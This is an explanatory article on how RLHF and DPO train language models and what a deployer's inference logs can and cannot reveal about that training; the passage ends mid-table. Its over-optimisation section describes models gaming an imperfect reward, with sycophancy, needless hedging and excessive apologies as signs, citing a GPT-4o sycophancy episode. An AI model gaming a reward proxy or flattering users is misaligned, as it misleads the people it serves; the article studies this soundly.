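# RLHF and DPO: how they change a language model's answers, and what a deployer can record

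## How a language model is trained and who can observe it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods of training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, once the model can write fluent text. Much of a modern assistant's manner comes from these methods, including its tone, its layout and some of its readiness to refuse. The *provider* is the organisation that trains a model and offers it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the model in its own product. The deployer usually keeps an *inference log*, a record of each call to the model with the input, the output and the settings. How much a deployer can learn about preference training from this log depends on what the training changes and what the deployer can access.

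*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many open models with these methods, illustrates the change by comparing how two models complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no training as an assistant, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, John McCain and a string of calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built from the same base, also names Bush, but adds only the dates of his two terms and stops.

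### Tokens and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a *policy*, and the term is also used for a model in training.

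*Sampling* means picking each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Before sampling, the software adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature (T). It raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them to add up to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. When the temperature is close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Because sampling is random, a logged answer is only one of those the same model might have given to the same prompt.

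The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since products of many small numbers are awkward, everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, x the prompt, y the answer, y_t its token at position t, and y_<t the tokens before that one. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a log probability (*logprob* for short) of −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11, or about −1.02. No term in the sum can be positive, so a long answer nearly always has a lower log probability than a short one, whatever its quality. Besides the user's question, the prompt x includes the deployer's standing instructions and the special tokens that separate speakers. A change in any of these can shift every term in the sum.

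### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the usual amount as 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The result is a *base model*, which continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany instead of answering.

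Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same prediction task but changes the data to prompts with good answers. Training normally scores the model only on the answer's tokens, so it learns to write replies rather than questions. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples in 2022, and Tülu 3 used about a million in 2024, most of which were generated by other models.

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model only good answers, while preference training also shows it worse ones. Each training example is a *preference pair*, which is a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In an example from Lambert's talk, the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One answer describes the Apollo program culminating in a lunar landing and astronauts collecting samples. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two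 astronauts walk around and come home safely. When an annotator picks the second answer, the prompt and the two answers become a preference pair.

The label does not record whether the annotator liked the short words, the happy ending or the missing date. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, notes that a binary preference shows which answer was preferred but not by how much, and that it can mix up factual, stylistic and safety reasons. Anyone who later looks in the training data for the reason behind a behaviour may not find it, because often no reason was recorded.

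RLHF first uses preference pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, with no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning loop. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, treats this simplification as DPO's main attraction.

The last stage in many recipes is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs tests on code, and the result is the reward. The Tülu 3 team named this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) in 2024, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model in 2025. In November 2026, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* described reinforcement learning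 on verifiable or rubric-graded tasks as a standard stage. A rubric is a list of criteria for a grader.

This order is a convention that developers don't always follow. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tracks several open models through training, reports that Apertus 1.5 8B went through supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. One line of OLMo 3 skips supervised fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

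### Measuring how far a model has moved

RLHF and DPO both measure change against a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from the start of preference training. This is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, so comparing against the base model instead would wrongly attribute the effects of fine-tuning to preference training. The change for a single answer is measured by its *log-ratio*, which is its log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means the answer has become more likely.

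*KL divergence* is the average of this log-ratio over answers that the trained policy itself produces:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers y, π_ref is the reference model, and the logarithm of the fraction is the log-ratio. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. For example, suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model assigns each a probability of 0.5 while the trained policy assigns them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51, so the KL divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one.

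RLHF multiplies the KL divergence by a coefficient, *beta* (β), and subtracts the result from the reward. DPO builds the same coefficient into its loss. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model. Some current reinforcement-learning runs omit the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, for example, reports training without one.

Computing any of these numbers takes the probabilities of both models on the same text. A log of answers alone contains neither.

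### From Atari games to chat assistants

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to train a program to play Atari games. People compared pairs of short clips of the program playing, a second network learned to predict which clip they would pick, and the program trained to maximise the predicted score. Researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019. InstructGPT (2022) then established the three-step recipe of supervised fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that its reward model drew on 33,000 prompts and its reinforcement learning on 31,000. OpenAI said that it trained the first ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

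Rafael Rafailov and colleagues posted DPO in May 2023. It had little effect until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that it worked well with a lower learning rate than people had been using. Through 2024 it was the dominant method for open models. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, gives a practitioner's rule of thumb that DPO provides about 80 per cent or more of the final performance at far lower cost. He also writes in his book that reinforcement learning methods still perform better.

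### Who uses what in 2025 and 2026

Among developers who publish their training recipes, mainly those with the most open models still use DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report, covers supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning, and Apertus 1.5 also has a DPO stage. But human feedback has become scarce. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two sets of OLMo 3's DPO data, each with about 125,000 pairs, that don't need a person to compare answers. In one, a heuristic prefers a stronger model's answer to a weaker model's. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those of a pool of 23 open models.

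NVIDIA still uses RLHF, under that name and in several rounds. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pipeline that begins with supervised fine-tuning and a broad round of training on verifiable rewards. NVIDIA then trains more than ten specialist "teacher" models and merges their skills into one student by distillation, in which the student writes answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. NVIDIA uses RLHF to train the chat teacher. The reward model is *generative*, meaning that it is a language model that reasons about two answers before it scores them. Developers can give it written principles to apply, and can change those principles without retraining it. Human judgements enter at an earlier stage, as preference data. For a smaller model in the same family, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists two sets of preference data, HelpSteer3 and a collection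 of votes from the comparison site LMArena, together with synthetic safety data.

For tasks that no program can check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing the conventional reward model, which needs extensive human annotation, with rubrics and a generative judge. The model being trained is also the judge, and it learns both roles at once with what the developers call a minimal set of human annotations. Whether this still counts as RLHF depends partly on how broadly the term is used. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* states that most large pipelines still rely mainly on binary preference labels, but DeepSeek's account is a reason not to assume this of any particular model.

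The leading closed developers disclose much less. The pages on training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mention "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in a written constitution, and crowd workers who help with "preference selection", but neither RLHF nor DPO. The corresponding section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is no more specific. It says that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which helps them follow OpenAI's policies. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists users, human trainers and researchers among its data sources. A deployer can infer from these disclosures that human comparisons are probably used somewhere in training, but not which method used them, on which pairs or with what β.

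### What each party can observe

Access comes in three levels, and they differ less in the answers themselves than in everything around them.

| | Provider | Deployer with open weights | Deployer with an API only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs, reward model, β | Yes | Only if published | Only if published |
| Reference model and other checkpoints | Yes | Only if released | Rarely |
| Probability of any token in any text | Yes | Yes | Only what the API returns |
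| The deployer's prompts and answers | When it hosts the model | Yes | Yes |

One model can be available at two of these levels. DeepSeek offers V4 both through an API and as weights under the MIT licence, so two deployers of V4 may be able to record different things.

A deployer who has the weights can compute the log probability of any answer, including answers the model never gave. Computing the log-ratio also requires the answer's log probability under the reference model, so the provider must have released that model too. OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 meet this requirement because a checkpoint was published after each training stage. Distillation makes the effect of RLHF harder to isolate. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, RLHF was applied to a chat teacher, and its effects reached the released model later, when many teachers were merged into it. As a result, no checkpoint of the released model differs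 from the final version only in lacking RLHF.

A deployer with only API access gets the text and whatever other fields the provider returns, which for some APIs include a few log probabilities. The deployer may not even know which model answered. According to Anthropic, when the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a risky topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead. A log that records only the requested model would then name the wrong one.

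All three levels share a problem that better logging cannot fix. Preference training ends before the first user types anything, so the log records the model's behaviour but not the training that caused it. A refusal by Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, could have come from the about 135,000 safety examples in its supervised fine-tuning data, the safety tasks in its round of verifiable rewards, the RLHF applied to its chat teacher, or an instruction from the deployer. The stages also overlap. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that, to build the chat examples for supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA sampled several candidate answers from another developer's model and used a preference-trained reward model to choose the best, so preferences shaped the model's answers before the preference training stage began.

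Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training, with the same prompts and settings, comes closest to isolating its effect on a model's answers. The OLMo 2 checkpoints allow this comparison. Someone has to run it as an experiment, however, because the log of a model in ordinary use contains answers from only one of the two checkpoints.

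## How RLHF works: a learned reward and a limit on change

RLHF trains a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, but limits how far the language model may move from the reference model. The limit exists because the score only estimates what people prefer, and it is least reliable for answers unlike the ones they compared.

### Collecting comparisons

A developer samples several answers to each prompt and pays people to say which are better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Applicants took a screening test that measured, among other things, how well they spotted harmful text. Most prompts came from customers trying out earlier models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experiments. More than 96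 per cent of the data was in English.

The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

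Contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Their labels also depended on the team's priorities. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, contractors put helpfulness first in labelling the training data, but the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A contractor could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

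### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is normally a language model with a new last layer. Instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary, this layer outputs one number for the prompt and answer together, the score r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

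Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 0.73, and if it scores 2 points higher, its chance rises to 0.88.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

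$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, which makes the correction nearly three times as strong. According to Lambert, developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a higher score on one prompt than on another doesn't necessarily mean a better answer. The InstructGPT team set a zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' own demonstration answers averaged 0. The formula also assumes that each answer has a single strength and that disagreement is noise around it. If half the annotators want a formal reply and half want a chatty one,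 the two replies get equal scores, as they would if no annotator had a preference.

OpenAI trained all the InstructGPT policies, including the largest at 175 billion parameters, against 6-billion-parameter reward models, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward models by holding out one group of contractors at a time. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices of contractors whose labels were in the training data and 69.6 per cent of the held-out contractors' choices, roughly as well as one contractor's opinion predicts another's choice.

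### Putting a price on change

The rest of RLHF is a search for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. On its own, it would favour a policy that always gave the highest-scoring answer. The second term is the KL penalty. There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the software estimates the divergence by averaging the log-ratios of the answers the policy samples during training. An individual log-ratio can be negative, although the average over all possible answers cannot.

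Because the average is over the policy's own answers, the penalty is much larger for making a rare answer common than for abandoning answers. If a policy gives half its probability to an answer that had a probability of 0.001 under the reference model, and scales down the rest evenly, its KL divergence is about 2.8. If it instead drops answers that held half of the reference model's probability, and scales up the rest evenly, its KL divergence is 0.69.

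### The best possible policy

This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines. Put both terms under one average and divide by −β, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β). These products do not generally add up to one. Dividing each by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

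$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimise equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). The policy does not affect Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero, its minimum, only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is π\*.

Take a prompt with only three possible answers:

| | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
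|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Answer C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to 2.15, and dividing each by that total gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.064 at a KL divergence of 0.297, for a net result of 0.767. Leaving the model unchanged would give a net result of 0.5. Always giving answer C would give a reward of 2 but a divergence of 2.303, for a net result of −0.303.

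Answer B becomes more likely than before at β = 1 and less likely at β = 0.5, although its reward is the same in both cases. Its probability depends on the other answers as well as its own reward, so a drop in how often a model gives some kind of answer does not show that the reward model gave it a low reward. The formula also implies that an answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, so in the exact solution RLHF only reweights answers that the reference model could already give.

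Training cannot use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible strings of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by trial and error.

### One training step with PPO

The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLMs*, list it for InstructGPT, GPT-4 and InternLM2, among other models. In reinforcement-learning terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. One step goes as follows:

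1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the software stores the probability of each token at that moment.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer. The reference model supplies its own probabilities for the same tokens, and the software subtracts β times the log-ratio at every token.
3. A *value model*, which is one more copy of the network, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that followed and this prediction is the token's *advantage*.
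4. The optimiser makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, typically in one to four updates. The policy then writes new answers and the cycle starts again.

Large updates can wreck a policy, so PPO limits how much it can gain from changing any one token. For the token at position t with advantage A_t, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

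where ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by the one stored in the first step, and the clip function holds ρ_t between the two limits. Say ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage started at a probability of 0.10. Once its probability passes 0.12, it contributes nothing more to the update. With a negative advantage, the push stops below 0.08. If an update has moved the token in the wrong direction, the limit does not apply and the correction goes through in full.

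The clip restrains how far the policy moves from where it was a few updates earlier, while the KL penalty restrains its total change from the reference model. With the clip alone, many small updates can still add up to a large change.

Answers cut off by the length limit need separate treatment. The reward model has learned from complete answers, and its scores for truncated ones are unpredictable. The usual fix, described by Lambert, is to score only answers that end properly and give the others a fixed penalty.

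### How GRPO differs

The value model takes up memory and is hard to train well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whereas with PPO's value model a good opening and a bad ending can get different ones. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but normally adds the KL penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

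Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to lopsided groups. If a program marks one answer out of eight as correct, that answer's advantage is 2.65. If it marks four as correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed removing the division for this reason. Lambert points out that removing it has a drawback, because a rare success on a hard problem may be the signal worth amplifying.

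Many developers drop the KL penalty when they train reasoning models, but training on the model's own samples seems to limit harmful drift even without it. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) that Lambert recounts, a model learned to navigate city streets from written compass directions and was then tested on directions that used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3 per cent.

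### InstructGPT's results

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Contractors preferred the largest to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included example exchanges. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. People who had supplied no training labels preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

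These figures combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. InstructGPT won 73.4 per cent of the time against the 175-billion-parameter model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. This is the headline figure that comes closest to measuring the effect of RLHF alone.

On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. InstructGPT still accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

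RLHF also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the losses, the team added ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text to the PPO updates, which already used the reward and KL penalty. This recovered much of the lost performance without lowering contractors' ratings, and the released InstructGPT was trained this way.

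### When the reward and the goal part company

The score only approximates what people want, and optimising it hard enough eventually makes the answers worse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, called *reward over-optimisation* in RLHF. Unlike in overfitting, the policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but higher reward no longer means better answers.

Measuring this requires knowing true preferences throughout training, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true preferences. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers kept a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then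 optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both PPO and *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, levelled off and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple formulas fit the gold score R:

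$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it bends down. Each method and reward model has its own values of a and b. For example, with invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and returns to its starting value at 16. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

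Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores held up longer. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the same KL figure from two methods does not represent the same amount of optimisation.

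Gao and colleagues attribute the curve to two main causes. The first is noise in the proxy score, since choosing high-scoring answers partly means choosing answers whose scores are too high by chance. In their simple model, this slows the rise in the gold score but cannot reverse it. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, answers outside the range that the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

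It is unclear whether the KL penalty prevents any of this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Lambert, however, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. On either account, β limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors.

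The experiment also used a gold model in place of a person, so it leaves out any gap between what annotators choose and what users need. Real preference data show a similar pattern. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. When they trained a language model against one of them, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. Lambert lists stock phrases, needless hedging, excessive apologies and sycophancy among the common signs of over-optimization in deployed chat models. Sycophancy became notorious with a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

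### What later work has added

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in PPO also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

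$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Below log M, a larger K brings real gains. Above it, the data have nothing more to give, and further movement risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The returns on data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about a quarter.

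Aouad and colleagues tested the part of this rule about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward and plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the square root of log M fit significantly better. Both forms fit far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, so the diminishing returns are well supported even if the exact formula is less so. The pattern also held when random noise flipped about a third of the labels. However, the experiments only reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model, and the paper leaves human preferences and policy training to future work.

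In a bleaker 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, which Aouad and colleagues build on, an agent that optimises an imperfect objective over a large enough space of outcomes ends in catastrophe with high probability. Practical remedies such as combining several reward models and scoring uncertain answers pessimistically reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. By the formula of Gao and colleagues, splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds adds b·d·log k to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same in every round.

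### What stays behind when training ends

A provider can monitor all of this during training. Lambert notes that researchers follow the KL divergence closely, partly because a very large value can be a sign of a bug. The quantities they monitor come from models and samples that are not used to run the finished policy.

| Quantity | Where it arises | What recomputing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' rankings and the answers they rejected | Collecting comparisons | Nothing can recreate them; the provider must share the data |
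| Reward scores | Every sampled answer | The same version of the reward model, and the samples |
| Value predictions and advantages | Every PPO step | The value model as it was at that step |
| Low-scoring samples, including the rest of each GRPO group | Every training step | The provider's saved samples |
| KL curve | The whole run | The reference model, all the intermediate checkpoints and the training prompts |

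The released weights include none of these, only the policy's final parameters. Even β is missing, because it is a training setting rather than part of the model. A deployer that also has the reference model can use its own prompts to estimate the final point of the KL curve, but not the earlier points.

Some developers publish their reward models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model used as the gold model in the 2026 experiments. A deployer can score logged answers with a published model, but the scores will match those from training only if the provider used the same one, and the deployer cannot tell from the policy's weights which reward model was used.

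## How DPO works: training directly on preference pairs

DPO uses the same preference pairs as RLHF and has the same goal, a high reward at a limited KL divergence, but in its basic form the model generates no answers during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by inverting the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Instead of starting with a reward and finding the best policy for it, as RLHF does, DPO starts with a policy, works out the reward for which that policy would be the best, and fits this reward to the pairs.

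### From the exact solution to a loss

The best policy π\* multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides the result by the total, Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is β times the answer's log-ratio. The second term, β log Z(x), contains a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. However, Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

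The three-answer example from the previous section shows this at β = 1, where log Z is 0.77. Answer C has a log-ratio of 1.23 and answer B has one of 0.23. Adding 0.77 to each gives their rewards, 2 and 1. The difference between the two answers is 1 with or without the 0.77, and the formula uses only that difference.

Putting the log-ratios into the reward model's loss, with the policy in training π in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

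$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Each pair requires four log probabilities, one for each answer under each model. The answers are fixed and the reference model is frozen, so the software can compute the reference model's two log probabilities before training starts.

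DPO inherits two assumptions from the reward model: each answer has a single strength, and the Bradley-Terry formula connects strengths with choices. It also assumes that the search covers every possible policy, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives as a condition for the exact solution. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some policies.

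### What one update does

Call the expression inside σ the margin, m. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. A pair that the model ranks the wrong way round, with a margin of −2, gets a weight of 0.88, while a pair with a margin of +2 gets 0.12. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

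The weight never reaches zero, so further passes over the same data keep widening the margins, including those of mislabelled pairs.

Suppose that β is 0.1, and that the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −44 and the rejected answer −39. The last two columns show two places where training might take this pair:

| | Start | Chosen answer rises | Both answers fall |
|---|---|---|---|
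| Log probability, chosen | −44 | −42 | −46 |
| Log probability, rejected | −39 | −40 | −45 |
| Log-ratio, chosen | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Log-ratio, rejected | 0 | −1 | −6 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The loss depends only on how much the chosen answer's probability has risen relative to the rejected answer's. In the middle case, the chosen answer becomes about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected answer falls to about a third of its former probability. In the last case, the chosen answer falls to about a seventh of its former probability, but the loss is lower than in the middle case because the rejected answer falls to about 1/400 of its former probability.

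The rejected answer also remains more likely than the chosen one in every column. The chosen answer would have to gain more than 5 on the rejected one to overtake it, which for this pair means a loss below 0.47. This threshold varies from pair to pair, so a low average loss does not show that the model now prefers the chosen answers.

### Likelihood displacement

The last column shows *likelihood displacement*, in which the loss falls while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the probability these two lose must go to others. This does no harm if it goes to paraphrases of the chosen answer.

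The loss does not guarantee this. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two answers and 0 to a third. The data contains one pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. The loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has a probability of zero, however the other two share the rest. A policy that gives the first answer 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss. RLHF's exact solution could not be this policy, because it gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference model.

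Razin and colleagues tested for the effect in a simple setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token saying whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preference pair. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

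| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
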